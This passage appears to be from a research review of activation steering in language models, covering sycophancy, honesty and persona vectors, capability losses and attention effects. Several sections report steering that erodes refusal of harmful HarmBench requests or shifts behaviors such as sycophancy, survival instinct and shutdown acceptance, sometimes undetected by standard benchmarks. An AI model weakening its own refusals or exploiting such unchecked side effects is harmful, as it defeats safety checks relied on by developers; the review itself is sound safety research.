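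Before steering, adding an irrelevant passage lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.46, but lowered Qwen's from 0.42 to 0.25. Llama was much less resistant after steering, scoring between 0.21 and 0.25 with an irrelevant passage.

The training data probably explain this. Whenever a training example included a passage, the passage contained the desired answer. A vector derived from such examples could encode "take the answer from the passage" without any check that the passage answers the question. The added examples without a passage couldn't correct this, because they only showed the model what to do when there was nothing to copy from.

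Goyal and Daumé counted exact matches with the original answer, so "Kentucky" and "the passage doesn't say" would both count as failures. They interpret the drop as greater susceptibility to misleading text, which fits the training data. But some of the lost points could come from models that noticed the passage was no help and declined to answer, which a developer of a search assistant might prefer.

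### Newer tests of honesty vectors

The models above were steered toward facts or passages. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead uses the MASK benchmark to test whether steering makes models state what they hold to be true. When a prompt pressed it to lie, unsteered Llama 3.3 70B answered honestly in 53.6 percent of cases. Three steering methods raised this to 75.5, 77.1 and 81.2 percent. The gains were largest for known facts and for facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for statistics.

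These are target effects. To look for off-target effects, *AntiPaSTO* (2026) adds control questions about arbitrary preferences to a set of moral dilemmas, such as whether the model should choose blue or red as its favorite color. Honesty steering shouldn't change these answers, so any change counts against the method's score. Because the model answers the dilemmas and the control questions in the same yes-or-no format, the control can expose a vector that only pushes the model toward "yes". It can't show whether the model refuses more requests or hedges more. The best evidence on hedging is still the 2023 finding that "I have no comment" answers increased, and the closest evidence on refusal comes from vectors against hallucination, which are discussed with the persona vectors below.

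### Sycophancy in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues built their CAA sycophancy vector from questions about politics and language-processing research. Steering with it changed the model's free-text answers as intended. When a user professed belief in the healing power of crystals, adding the vector to Llama 2 7B Chat produced an explanation of how crystals "balance the body's energy fields". Subtracting it produced an answer that no scientific evidence supports the claim. GPT-4 rated the sycophancy of 50 such answers from 0 to 10, and the average was 0.26 with the vector subtracted, 0.58 without steering and 1.26 with the vector added.

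On 50 multiple-choice questions, subtracting the sycophancy vector made both models less sycophantic, as intended. Adding it also made them slightly less sycophantic, even though the questions had the same format as those used to build the vector. The 7B model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.69 without steering, 0.54 with the vector subtracted and 0.62 with it added. For the 13B model, the values were 0.63, 0.56 and 0.60.

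van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, had even less success with a sycophancy vector from political questions alone. It had a negligible effect on Llama 2 7B Chat in either direction, while their vectors for other behaviors, such as short-sightedness and wealth-seeking, worked. They suspect that the narrower choice of questions explains the difference from the CAA result. They also discarded any setting at which the model gave the same letter to more than 95 percent of the questions, which may have excluded some strong settings.

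Panickssery and colleagues tested for side effects on MMLU and TruthfulQA, both reduced to two options per question. They report the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the correct option:

| | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.63 to 0.58. The paper describes the effect on MMLU as not significant, but guessing scores 0.50 on a two-option test, so the model lost 0.05 of its 0.13 margin over chance. The loss was not specific to sycophancy, since subtracting the vectors for five other behaviors also lowered the score, to between 0.57 and 0.61. Only the refusal vector had the opposite effect, lowering the score when added and raising it slightly when subtracted.

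The TruthfulQA result matched the direction Panickssery and colleagues had predicted. They reasoned that a sycophantic model would repeat popular misconceptions because it expects the user to hold them. In the 7B model, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the score by 0.01 and adding it lowered the score by 0.05. Individual categories varied much more. In the 13B model, subtracting the vector raised the score on misinformation from 0.73 to 0.84, but lowered it on religion from 0.72 to 0.66 and on stereotypes from 0.73 to 0.68. Panickssery and colleagues call the overall effect small and say it needs further study.

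Subtracting the vector therefore improved performance on TruthfulQA, which is full of popular falsehoods, but reduced it on MMLU, which tests ordinary knowledge. This could happen if steering made the model more likely to reject any claim it reads, because rejecting a claim is correct more often on TruthfulQA than on MMLU.

### A vector that says "correct"

An experiment on deception provides more direct evidence of such a general effect. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) showed models an MMLU question with one proposed answer and asked whether that answer was correct. Right and wrong proposed answers each made up half of their measure. To find out whether models fall for misleading explanations because they are sycophantic, they repeated the test on Llama 2, adding or subtracting the CAA sycophancy vector at strength 1.

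The table shows how often the models called the proposed answer correct before they saw any explanation, in percent.

| | 7B, right answers | 7B, wrong answers | 13B, right answers | 13B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector subtracted | 8.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Unsteered | 77.2 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 35.5 |
| Vector added | 99.5 | 99.8 | 93.1 | 92.1 |

The vector works almost like a switch between "correct" and "incorrect", with little regard for the answer in question. Let a be the share of right answers that the model calls correct, and b the share of wrong answers that it calls correct. If right and wrong answers are equally common, then

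accuracy = ½ (a + 1 − b)

and a model that says "correct" every time scores 50 percent, as does one that never says it. With the vector added, accuracy was about 50 percent in both models. Heitkoetter and colleagues report that this degraded the 7B model to random guessing, which is true, but by the same formula the unsteered 7B model was already at 51 percent. The 13B model is the better test. It fell from 56 percent to 50 or 51 with the vector added, and to 53 with it subtracted.

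This bias is unsurprising given how the vector was built. Neither option in the CAA opinion questions is factually correct, so the examples can't distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. The proposed answers in this experiment also didn't come from a user with an opinion. The vector apparently encoded something broader than sycophancy, namely accepting or rejecting statements in general.

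### Separating false agreement from true agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues designed their examples to teach that difference. They built one vector for agreement with false claims (sycophantic agreement), one for agreement with true claims (genuine agreement) and one for exaggerated praise of the user. For each vector they steered one layer at a time and recorded the change in the target behavior and the larger of the changes in the other two. A layer counted as selective if the target moved by at least 3 percentage points and by at least three times as much as either other behavior. (They treated any smaller change in the others as 1 point, to avoid dividing by almost nothing.)

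| Model | Vector | Average target change (points) | Average largest other change (points) | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
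| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

The off-target changes are small compared with the target changes in every row, though Llama's praise vector moved another behavior by 7.9 points on average. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a family of behaviors that researchers can steer separately.

In the first layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They diverge from around layer 10, reach a cosine similarity of about 0.07 by layer 25, and move somewhat closer again after layer 30. The praise direction stays separate from both at every layer. Selective steering becomes possible at around layer 20. A vector from an early layer would therefore capture both kinds of agreement, even if the examples used to build it were carefully labeled.

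The evidence that steering is selective also depends on the data, which consisted of arithmetic problems and simple facts. Vennemeyer and colleagues independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise, and they kept only questions that the model could answer. This filter makes the labels clean but weakens the steering test, because the unsteered model already agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones. Even if a vector toward sycophantic agreement promoted agreement of every kind, agreement with true claims had almost no room to rise. Likewise, when they steered away from genuine agreement, agreement with false claims had almost no room to fall. A single agreement direction could therefore look selective in both tests.

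Two further results make that explanation less likely. Before steering one behavior, Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the other two behaviors' directions from its vector, and the vector still worked selectively. They also ran a harder test without the filter, using TruthfulQA questions with a user's guess attached, such as that a secret military base lies under Denver's airport. The unsteered Qwen3 30B agreed with false guesses in 49.8 percent of its answers and with true ones in 6.2 percent, so both rates had room to rise. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as the others. For genuine agreement the ratio was 2.9, just below their threshold for a selective layer.

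On SYCON-Bench, in which a user presses a false assumption for up to five turns, the vector for sycophantic agreement made Qwen3 30B give in 0.26 turns earlier. The vector for genuine agreement changed this by only 0.02 turns. But the two vectors had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position. The sycophantic agreement vector added 0.14 reversals per conversation, and the genuine agreement vector added 0.10.

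These results also help explain why a single sycophancy vector often works. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Belrose (2023), which implies that a difference-in-means vector computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction of each behavior in the mixture. Such a vector can shift several kinds of agreement at once, so a developer who sees sycophancy fall may not notice that genuine agreement has also fallen.

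### Persona vectors

Researchers have also derived steering vectors from descriptions of a character instead of from labeled questions. These persona vectors come in two kinds. Researchers obtain role vectors by comparing a model playing a part, such as a judge, with the same model acting as its usual assistant. "Persona Vectors" (Chen et al., 2025) introduced trait vectors, which are derived from contrasting replies that an automated process generates from the description of a trait, such as sycophancy or hallucination.

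*Playing Devil's Advocate* compares a CAA sycophancy vector with vectors for three roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3 32B. The roles come from a library that Lu and colleagues (2026) made for other purposes. The user states an opinion on each of 300 philosophical questions, and the main measure is how strongly the model prefers the answer that matches it. On average, the role vectors reduced this preference 68 percent as much as CAA did in Gemma and 98 percent as much in Qwen. Skeptic lowered the share of sycophantic answers in Gemma by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than CAA's 8.9.

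In Qwen, part of the role vectors' reduction in sycophancy may have little to do with the roles. Ten random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy, by very different amounts, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Gemma, random vectors had almost no effect, and the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. CAA's effect in Qwen is also not clearly separated from those of random vectors, so the match between CAA and the roles is less informative there than it appears from the 98 percent figure.

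Steering Gemma toward the Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator roles, however, barely increased its sycophancy. The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. Vectors that reduce agreement by similar amounts can therefore point in quite different directions, and their side effects may differ.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for side effects of the trait vectors on refusal. They mainly studied preventative steering, in which a developer adds the vector while fine-tuning the model on data that encourage the trait, then removes it before using the model. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the model's weights shift less toward it. Chen and Arditi (2025) had recommended the method because it preserves MMLU scores.

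Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. The next table compares no steering with the highest strength. The harmful requests come from the HarmBench test.

| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
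| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

After fine-tuning without steering, the trait scores were between 89 and 100 percent. The hallucination vector therefore affected refusal much more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths of 1.25 or less, while the hallucination score was still above 96 percent. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths and coherence stayed steady, so the usual checks would not have revealed the change in refusal.

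The size of the effect probably reflects the training data more than the vector. Without steering, models fine-tuned on the hallucination data answered far more harmful requests than the same models fine-tuned on the sycophancy data. In Llama, the attack success rates were 61 and 8 percent, respectively. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data eroded refusal and that steering partly prevented this. If so, the result doesn't show that subtracting a hallucination vector from an ordinary model while it runs would make it refuse more harmful requests. They also tried steering models while they ran, but measured only the trait and coherence. This brought the trait below 6 percent in every model. Coherence stayed above 89 percent except with Llama's hallucination vector, where it fell to 40 percent at strength 3.

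The sycophancy vector had smaller effects on refusal, and their direction varied by test. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while the share of unsafe XSTest prompts the model answered fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent. In Qwen2.5 14B, attack success on HarmBench did not change overall, but the share of unsafe XSTest prompts answered rose from 42 to 59 percent. A study using only one of these tests could therefore have found a gain, a loss or no effect. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which adds vectors while the model runs, finds that steering toward sycophancy generally raises attack success.

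### More accurate or only more disagreeable?

A vector against sycophancy should make a model reject false claims more often and still accept true ones. Vectors derived from agreement and disagreement have mostly made models reject true and false claims alike.

In Heitkoetter and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 13B, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the share of wrong answers that the model rejected from 64.5 to 97.4 percent. But the share of right answers that it accepted fell from 47.2 to 8.4 percent, and overall accuracy dropped by 3 points. A test that included only wrong answers would have shown a large gain in accuracy.

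Misleading explanations produced the same pattern. When an explanation argued for a wrong answer, subtraction cut the model's acceptance of that answer from 84.4 to 47.3 percent. When an explanation argued against a right answer, subtraction cut acceptance from 2.8 percent to zero. The steered model resisted persuasion more often only when resisting meant saying "incorrect". Heitkoetter and colleagues found no conclusive improvement in resistance to deception.

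The steered 13B model rarely called an answer correct, but it did so about three times as often for right answers as for wrong ones (8.4 against 2.6 percent). Without steering, the ratio was 1.3 to 1. If right and wrong answers are equally common, 76 percent of the answers that the steered model accepted were right, compared with 57 percent before. Subtracting the vector seems to have raised the model's threshold for saying "correct" while preserving much of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Weaker steering might have given a better balance, but Heitkoetter and colleagues tested only one strength in each direction.

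Buchan's vector against agreement had a similar fault, as it made Llama 3 8B agree less often with well-established facts. The TruthfulQA gains of 0.01 and 0.02 are too small to outweigh these losses, and the 0.02 gain came with a 0.05 loss on MMLU.

The role vectors did better on a small test. *Playing Devil's Advocate* gave Qwen3 32B eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, the model stated the correct fact in all 16 replies, as it did without steering and with the CAA vector. When told that water is a chemical element, the model steered toward Skeptic respectfully disagreed and explained that water is a compound. Three replies with the Devil's Advocate vector were too unclear to score.

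However, that test can miss needless disagreement, because an AI reviewer checked only whether the correct fact appeared in the reply. A model could have opened its answer to a true claim with "I must respectfully disagree" and still passed. The unsteered model also had a perfect score, so the test could not show whether steering improves accuracy. The result is evidence that two role vectors can reduce agreement on philosophical opinions without making the model get simple facts wrong.

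Vennemeyer and colleagues' vectors are the most promising candidates for a real gain in accuracy, because the examples used to build them separate false agreement from true agreement. Testing this would require questions on which the unsteered model often accepts both false and true claims, so that steering against sycophancy could reduce the false agreement and also harm the true agreement. But the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims on their filtered questions, and it rarely agreed with true guesses on their TruthfulQA questions.

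## Loss of knowledge, reasoning and fluency

Most of the vectors discussed so far lower MMLU or GSM8K scores by a few points at most, but amplifying a refusal feature cut Phi-3 Mini's GSM8K score by more than half. Results differ this much partly because researchers choose the steering strength differently. Many pick the strength that changes the target behavior most, then measure how much capability the model has lost. Raj set a limit on that loss first, then looked for the strongest steering that stayed within it.

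### Steering within a fixed budget

Raj applied CAA to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). He steered seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction or shutdown, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Steering each behavior up and down in each model gives 56 cases. For each case he allowed a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three protected benchmarks, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The selection rule has six steps:

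1. Build a vector for the behavior at every layer from one part of its questions, and give all seven vectors at a layer the same length.
2. On a second part of the questions, measure the average probability of the answer that shows the behavior. Scan all layers at strengths −1 and +1, then try nine strengths from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the most responsive one. Keep the layer where the largest increase and the largest decrease add up to the most.
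3. At that layer, run the protected benchmarks at every strength. For each benchmark, compute a 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy and take its lower end as a pessimistic estimate.
4. Reject any strength at which the worst of the three pessimistic estimates exceeds the budget.
5. Among the remaining strengths, which include zero, keep the one that moves the behavior furthest in the intended direction.
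6. Freeze the layer and strength, then retest both the behavior and the benchmarks on new questions.

A setting survives the retest if the behavior still moves clearly in the intended direction and all three pessimistic estimates stay within the budget.

With a budget of 1 point, the rule chose no steering in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the other 24 settings, 23 still changed the behavior in the retest, but only 9 stayed within the budget. Those 9 met both conditions, as did 40 of 55 settings with a budget of 3 points and 43 of 56 with a budget of 5. The average behavioral effect was stable, at 0.125 during selection and 0.124 in the retest, on a scale where 1 is certainty.

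Few settings survive the 1-point limit, but this doesn't show that the other 15 really lose more than 1 point. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4 percent of 1,500 MMLU questions, with as many gains as losses. The true change in accuracy is zero, but its standard error is √(0.04/1500), or about 0.5 points, which puts the lower end of the confidence interval about 1 point below zero. A harmless setting would then be close to failing. Noise alone would reach a 3-point limit only if steering changed whether the model was right on about 35 percent of the questions. The rule also favors strong settings that only just passed, and some of those will fail on new questions by chance. Raj acknowledges that cautious confidence bounds may explain part of the result.

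Raj then tested the settings from the 3-point budget on two tasks that the rule did not cover. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles, rose by an average of 6.6 percent. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points, but the confidence interval lay entirely below zero in only 14 of the 56 cases. The other 42 are inconclusive. Raj used 64 GSM8K questions, so a 10-point loss means six or seven more wrong answers, and a real loss of that size will often be hard to distinguish from chance. The average is better evidence than most of the individual results, but it comes from the same 64 questions.

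Some of these settings also damaged fluency. In free writing, Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of 24 replies within 4,096 tokens when refusal was suppressed, and 5 of 24 when hallucination was promoted. Both settings had passed selection on all three protected benchmarks.

### Steering compared with prompting

Developers can also change a model's behavior through the prompt, so prompting is a natural baseline for judging how much steering degrades a model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* makes this comparison for 23 methods in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Nineteen act on activations, two use prompts and two fine-tune the model. The model should work a target concept into its replies, and most of the 500 targets are unrelated to safety. GPT-4o mini rates how clearly each reply expresses the concept, from 0 to 2.

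The paper's composite side-effect score combines eleven measures:

- *Text quality:* fluency and relevance to the instruction.
- *Abilities:* MMLU, a set of language-understanding tasks (SuperGLUE), easy problems from the MATH benchmark, and the ability to follow exact instructions (IFEval).
- *Safety and reliability:* TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, attack success rate and over-refusal.

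For each measure, the decline d is the unsteered score minus the steered score, divided by the range of the scale. The sign is reversed where a lower score is better. The composite averages d over the concepts, then over the measures with equal weight:

S = (1/11) Σ d

A composite of 0.10 means an average decline of one tenth of the scale. Gains count as negative declines and can offset losses. The average can also obscure a severe loss on a single measure. If one measure falls from 1 to 0 and the other ten do not change, the composite is only 0.09.

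In both models, every activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the better prompting method also had a higher composite. Prompting isn't better for every purpose, though, because A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts the strength at each token, expressed the concepts more strongly. It raised expression by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12.

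The next table compares the two with difference in means, the simple method behind many safety vectors. It covers 50 of the concepts, using English prompts. All values are changes on scales from 0 to 2.

| Model | Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| | Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
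| Gemma 2 9B | Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Difference in means gained the least expression relative to the damage it did. In the 2B model, it reduced fluency nearly as much as it increased expression. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the gain was about the same, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled, to 0.61 and 0.58. A vector tested only in English may therefore do more damage in other languages than its developer expects.

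Equal weighting is a judgment call, so the paper repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 percent of them, no other setting beat the prompt on both expression and side effects. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, the figure dropped to 89 percent for the 2B model and 92 percent for the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might therefore find a steering method that suits them better than the prompt.

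To find out why weak steering sometimes raised off-target scores, the paper reversed the direction of steering in the 2B model and measured MMLU again. Some of the gains disappeared or became losses, which suggests that they came from the direction and not from small disturbances in general. This is what one would expect if accuracy A changes smoothly with the strength α:

A(α) ≈ A₀ + gα − cα²

The term gα is the effect of the direction itself, and cα² is the damage from moving the activation in any direction. If g is positive, accuracy stays above its starting value A₀ until α reaches g/c. Reversing the vector's sign turns the first term into a loss too. In the refusal experiments, light steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score and stronger steering ruined it, which fits the same pattern. The formula doesn't explain why a given concept should help with MMLU, and the reversal test covered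 only MMLU in the smaller model.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, also compared steering with prompting, but used Auto Steer, a commercial tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, at its default strength. Auto Steer turns a written request such as "be funny" into changes to a few sparse-autoencoder features. They tried 14 requests, four of them relevant to safety (such as being persuasive or misleading), on 171 MMLU questions. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o mini rated each reply's coherence and how well it met the request, both on five-point scales.

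| Model | Measure | No request | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| | Requested behavior | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| | Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| | Requested behavior | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

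The losses varied widely between requests. In the 8B model, steering toward a concise style left accuracy at 60.8 percent, but steering toward an educational and accessible style cut it to 24.7 percent, about the same as guessing among four options.

Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the steering and not to the requested styles, since prompting for the same styles caused none. That comparison is uneven, because prompting also changed the behavior less. Combining prompting with Auto Steer in the 8B model provides better evidence, because it produced both more of the requested behavior and higher accuracy than Auto Steer alone. The loss therefore doesn't depend only on how fully the model adopts the style.

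Whether the models lost knowledge is less clear. A reply with no properly marked answer counted as wrong, so rambling lowered accuracy even if the model still knew the answer. Coherence and accuracy correlated at 0.30 in the 8B model, which Sprejer and colleagues take as a sign that steering disrupts reasoning, but replies that never reach an answer would produce the same correlation. Sprejer and colleagues also tested no weaker setting, so the results show the harm at the tool's default settings but don't establish the minimum harm such steering must cause.

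### Activations outside the usual range

One explanation for these losses is that steering pushes activations outside the range that later layers can process properly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) develop this into a validity-decay account in *Why Steering Works*. They assume that training concentrates a layer's activations in or near a limited region, and that the rest of the network works reliably only there. A steering vector moves the activation along a straight line that eventually leaves this region.

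They model the remaining validity D at strength α as

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

where α₀ is the strength at which validity peaks, and L and p set how fast it declines. Positive and negative steering have separate values. The model's preference for the target concept then follows

preference = (aα + b) D(α) + c

Here a measures how well the vector lines up with the concept, and b and c are constants. For weak steering, D is close to 1 and preference grows in a nearly straight line. For stronger steering, the fall in D overtakes the growth in aα. General usefulness, which Xu and colleagues call utility, has no such growing term:

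utility = uD(α) + w

where u and w are constants.

For example, with α₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4. With a = 1, the steering term αD(α) is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 at the same strengths. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 increases the effect on preference by a quarter but reduces validity by more than a third, and doubling it again to 4 reduces both.

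To test the formulas, Xu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B toward psychopathy, power-seeking and a set of everyday concepts. Each prompt came with two reference answers, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite. They measured preference by the ratio of the two answers' probabilities and utility by their sum, both on a logarithmic scale. The formulas explained more than 95 percent of the variation in most settings. Changing the weights by fine-tuning, then scaling the change up or down, produced similar curves, so the trade-off isn't limited to steering vectors.

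A good fit is limited evidence because the utility formula has eight adjustable numbers, counting the separate values for each sign, and can fit almost any smooth, hump-shaped curve. The fits also use validity values inferred from the scores, not a measured distance from the region. Utility depends on the probability of two particular answers, so a steered model that prefers a third answer appears to have lost ability, even if that answer is good.

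Raj's experiments support the general idea. The longer the added vector was relative to a typical activation, the more the model's loss on WikiText-2 rose, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across behaviors and models. The idea also fits the earlier finding that subtracting the refusal vector raises the loss more than ablating its direction.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to the model's own activations, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The curved path moves the answers smoothly from one neighboring concept to the next, while the straight path produces answer patterns far from the model's normal ones. This supports the idea that activations usually stay within a certain region, at least for concepts with a clear order.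 The experiment does not establish whether refusal or honesty has a similar shape.

The direction in which steering moves the activations also seems to affect the kind of damage, even when the distance is about the same. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares strongly suppressing one feature with suppressing several features together. The two interventions distorted the activations almost equally, making them 1.57 and 1.50 times as long as before, with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the originals in both cases. Yet one produced filler about strategy and the other produced placeholder text. Since both outputs were damaged, distance may still predict how severe the damage is.

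The MMLU gains from weak steering raise a similar difficulty. Xu and colleagues assume that a concept's vector has almost no component along the direction for utility, and that all the damage therefore comes from leaving the region. If reversing a weak vector turns a gain into a loss, the vector's direction may also affect ability. The formula can fit such a gain by setting α₀ away from zero, but it doesn't predict which vectors will help.

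### Attention on the wrong tokens

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, propose a more specific cause, which is that steering draws the model's attention away from the tokens it needs. At each position, an attention head compares a query vector q with a key vector k for every available token. It converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to decide how much information to take from each token. The score for token j is

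s = (q · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the number of dimensions in the head. Luo and colleagues study steering that adds a vector r to the query at strength λ. This changes the score of token j by λ(r · kⱼ)/√d. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the weights unchanged, so what matters is how the change differs between two tokens i and j:

λ r · (kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d

A modest change in attention scores can have a large effect. If one important token has a score of 3 and nine unimportant ones each have a score of 0, the important token receives 69 percent of the attention. If steering narrows the gap to 1.5, its share falls to 33 percent.

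In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 percent of a head's attention in texts averaging 250 tokens. Query steering often reduced these tokens' share of attention, and higher strengths reduced it more. When the model was steered toward power-seeking and given a math problem about pizza, it generated a complaint that the price was missing, although the problem included it.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the shift causes the losses by removing the parts of the steering vector that move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones, in the 20 percent of attention heads most at risk. Ordinary query steering had cut accuracy from 75.2 to 22.5 percent on GSM8K and from 66.3 to 34.2 percent on ARC. With the edited vectors, accuracy was 66.6 percent on GSM8K and 65.0 percent on ARC, and the target behaviors stayed about as strong. The edited vectors kept most of their length,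 so weaker steering probably doesn't explain the improvement. In the most vulnerable heads, the removed parts also caused most of the lost accuracy, while the remaining parts produced most of the steering effect.

Steering should especially impair a model's ability to find one fact in a long text, because more unimportant tokens compete for attention. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to put its replies in quotation marks while it searched for such a fact. The steered model's accuracy fell from 99.5 percent in texts of about 1,000 tokens to 72.6 percent at 16,000 tokens, where the unsteered model scored 97.8 percent.

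This is good causal evidence for query steering, but most safety vectors are added to the residual stream. There they change queries, keys, values and the input to the feed-forward networks, so the simple formula no longer describes their full effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces refusal vectors through the model and finds that they act mainly through the attention values, the feed-forward networks and the final output step. Values determine what information a token passes on, not how much attention it gets, so refusal vectors probably don't produce refusal mainly by redirecting attention. Redirected attention could still cause some of the side effects, because these may arise through different parts of the model than refusal does.

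The attention and validity accounts are compatible, since misplaced attention could be one effect of pushing an activation outside its usual region. Researchers could separate them by steering a model equally on questions that depend on details in the prompt and on questions it can answer from memory. If attention is the main cause, performance should fall much more on the first kind.

### Why some studies find almost no loss

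The studies differ most clearly in how they choose the steering strength. Luo and colleagues also applied CAA to Llama 3.1 8B, one of Raj's four models, but chose the strength that maximized the target behavior. Accuracy fell from 75.2 to 14.0 percent on GSM8K, from 66.3 to 25.0 on ARC and from 70.5 to 27.5 on HellaSwag. The last two scores are close to guessing. With the same method and model, Raj rejected settings that lost more than 3 points on ARC or HellaSwag, and many settings remained. Claims about how CAA affects reasoning are therefore hard to interpret without the steering strength.

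Other studies show the same dependence on strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites a study by Soo and colleagues (2025) in which weak steering preserved abilities and stronger steering degraded them progressively more. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that uniform steering with honesty vectors made Qwen3.6 27B's replies less coherent as the strength rose.

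Filtering for small side effects can make a method look safer in the same way, as when Arditi and colleagues selected their refusal directions. But it does not protect abilities that the filter leaves untested. Raj capped the loss on MMLU, and his settings lost far more than that on GSM8K. The choice of benchmark to protect also matters, because the first to reach the limit was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag in the other three models.

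The effect of steering on a test score may depend as much on the test's format as on its subject. A multiple-choice test can be scored from the probability of a single letter, which gives steering little opportunity to interfere. When a model writes out a solution, steering can affect every token, and one early mistake can make the later steps wrong. If steering introduced an error into 2 percent of reasoning steps, a model that had solved every five-step problem would solve about 90 percent of them. This may be why Raj found larger losses on GSM8K than on his protected benchmarks, and why Sprejer and colleagues found large losses on MMLU, which they had turned into a test of written reasoning.

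Steering doesn't always harm written reasoning. Goyal and Daumé's vectors for reducing over-refusal slightly raised GSM8K scores in two Llama models. The effect on general ability may also depend on how many tokens are steered. Across four models and five tasks in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering only the first few tokens, or even one, often preserved more general ability than steering throughout, with similar control over the target behavior.

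## Whether overlap between directions explains off-target effects

Misplaced attention and activations outside their usual range may explain why a steered model gets worse in general. They don't explain why one vector weakens refusal while another strengthens it. For such specific effects, the usual explanation is that the directions for different behaviors overlap. The argument has four premises:

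- Each behavior corresponds to a direction in activation space.
- The directions for different behaviors overlap, so a push along one is partly a push along others.
- The overlap, measured by cosine similarity, predicts which other behaviors will change and whether they will increase or decrease.
- Removing the overlapping part of a steering vector therefore removes the off-target effect.

Developers rely on this reasoning when they compare a new vector with the refusal direction and treat a low cosine similarity as a sign that the vector is safe. Ong and colleagues describe this as the most widely used check.

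### Where the overlap might come from

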